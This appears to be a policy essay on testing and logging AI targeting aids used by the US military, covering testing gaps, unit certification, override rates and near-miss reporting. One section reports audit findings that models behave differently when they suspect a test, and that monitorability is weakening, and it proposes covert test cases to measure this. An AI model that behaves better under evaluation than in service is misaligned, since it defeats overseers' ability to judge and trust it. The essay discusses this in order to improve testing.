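The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover a program that only recommends targets, even when an officer approves nearly all its recommendations, because such a program is not a weapon. Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires testing but sets no error rate for a targeting aid and no minimum number of trials.

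Testing staff are also scarce. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink from 94 people to 46. Reviewing 3,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, which would occupy three people for the whole 30 days that his AI strategy allows between a model's release and its use. Each new model needs the test again, but the military can reuse the cases as long as the developers never obtain them. Reuse saves the much larger effort of establishing the truth about each site.

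Probasco and colleagues would have the units that use the software do part of the testing. They recommend formal qualifications for operators and frequent certification of whole units, because an aid that worked in one place can fail when the surroundings change. They also want each unit to have an AI safety officer. Local checks would catch problems that a central office misses, but a unit that certifies itself has a reason to pass. An outside tester could reduce the risk of undeserved passes by choosing the test cases and marking the results.

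### If the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in service. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) recounts that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company barely estimated how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal that effect, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

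Testers can measure how looking like a test affects the aid's behaviour in the same way that they measure the effect of insistent wording. They would run each case once with obvious signs of a test, such as invented place names and round coordinates, and once with the untidy details of a real request. If the aid points out missing radar passes in 90 percent of the obvious tests and 60 percent of the realistic ones, the lower figure better predicts how often it will do so in service.

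They can also hide test cases in ordinary work. Airport security services already project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A military version would have to avoid live targeting, where a fictional launcher could lead to a real strike, but staff could mix such cases into routine reviews of old target files.

### What to log in service

Probasco and colleagues want units to log the use and effectiveness of decision aids routinely and to share the data with trained evaluators. For each question, the log should record:

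- the request as the officer typed it, the deadline and who set it
- the software version, the sources it opened and their dates, and any faulty equipment
- every answer on the screen, with its probability, flags and time of display
- which comparisons the aid ran, including those that found nothing wrong
- what the officer decided, when, and the reason for any override
- what later evidence showed about the target

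A flag counts as ignored if it specified a check that could have finished before the deadline and the officer acted without that check. A near miss is a wrong answer that somebody caught before anyone fired.

Suppose the aid flags a missing check 500 times in a month, and in 300 of those cases the check would have taken longer than the deadline allowed. In the other 200, officers made the check 120 times and went ahead without it 80 times, so they ignored 40 percent of the flags they could have acted on. Counting all 380 unchecked cases out of 500 would raise the rate to 76 percent, but it would be wrong to blame the officers for the 300 checks they had no time to make. If many of those 300 targets were fixed buildings, which cannot move, the commander who set the deadlines has more to explain than the officers do.

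If 18 of the 120 checks showed that the aid's answer was wrong, the unit had 18 near misses. At the same rate, about 12 of the 80 unchecked answers would be wrong. The real number may be lower, because officers probably skip checks more often when they have other reasons to be sure. Later imagery of those 80 sites would help show how many were wrong.

To find warnings that the aid should have given but didn't, somebody has to review a random sample of unflagged targets, including some that nobody struck. The sample should be large enough for the error rate that the military cares about. At 30 unflagged targets a month, it would take more than eight years to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

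Officers may also stop recording their honest reasons if any entry can end a career. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA's confidential system, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar rule for near misses with decision aids would give the military more reports to learn from, and investigators could still pursue strikes that killed civilians.
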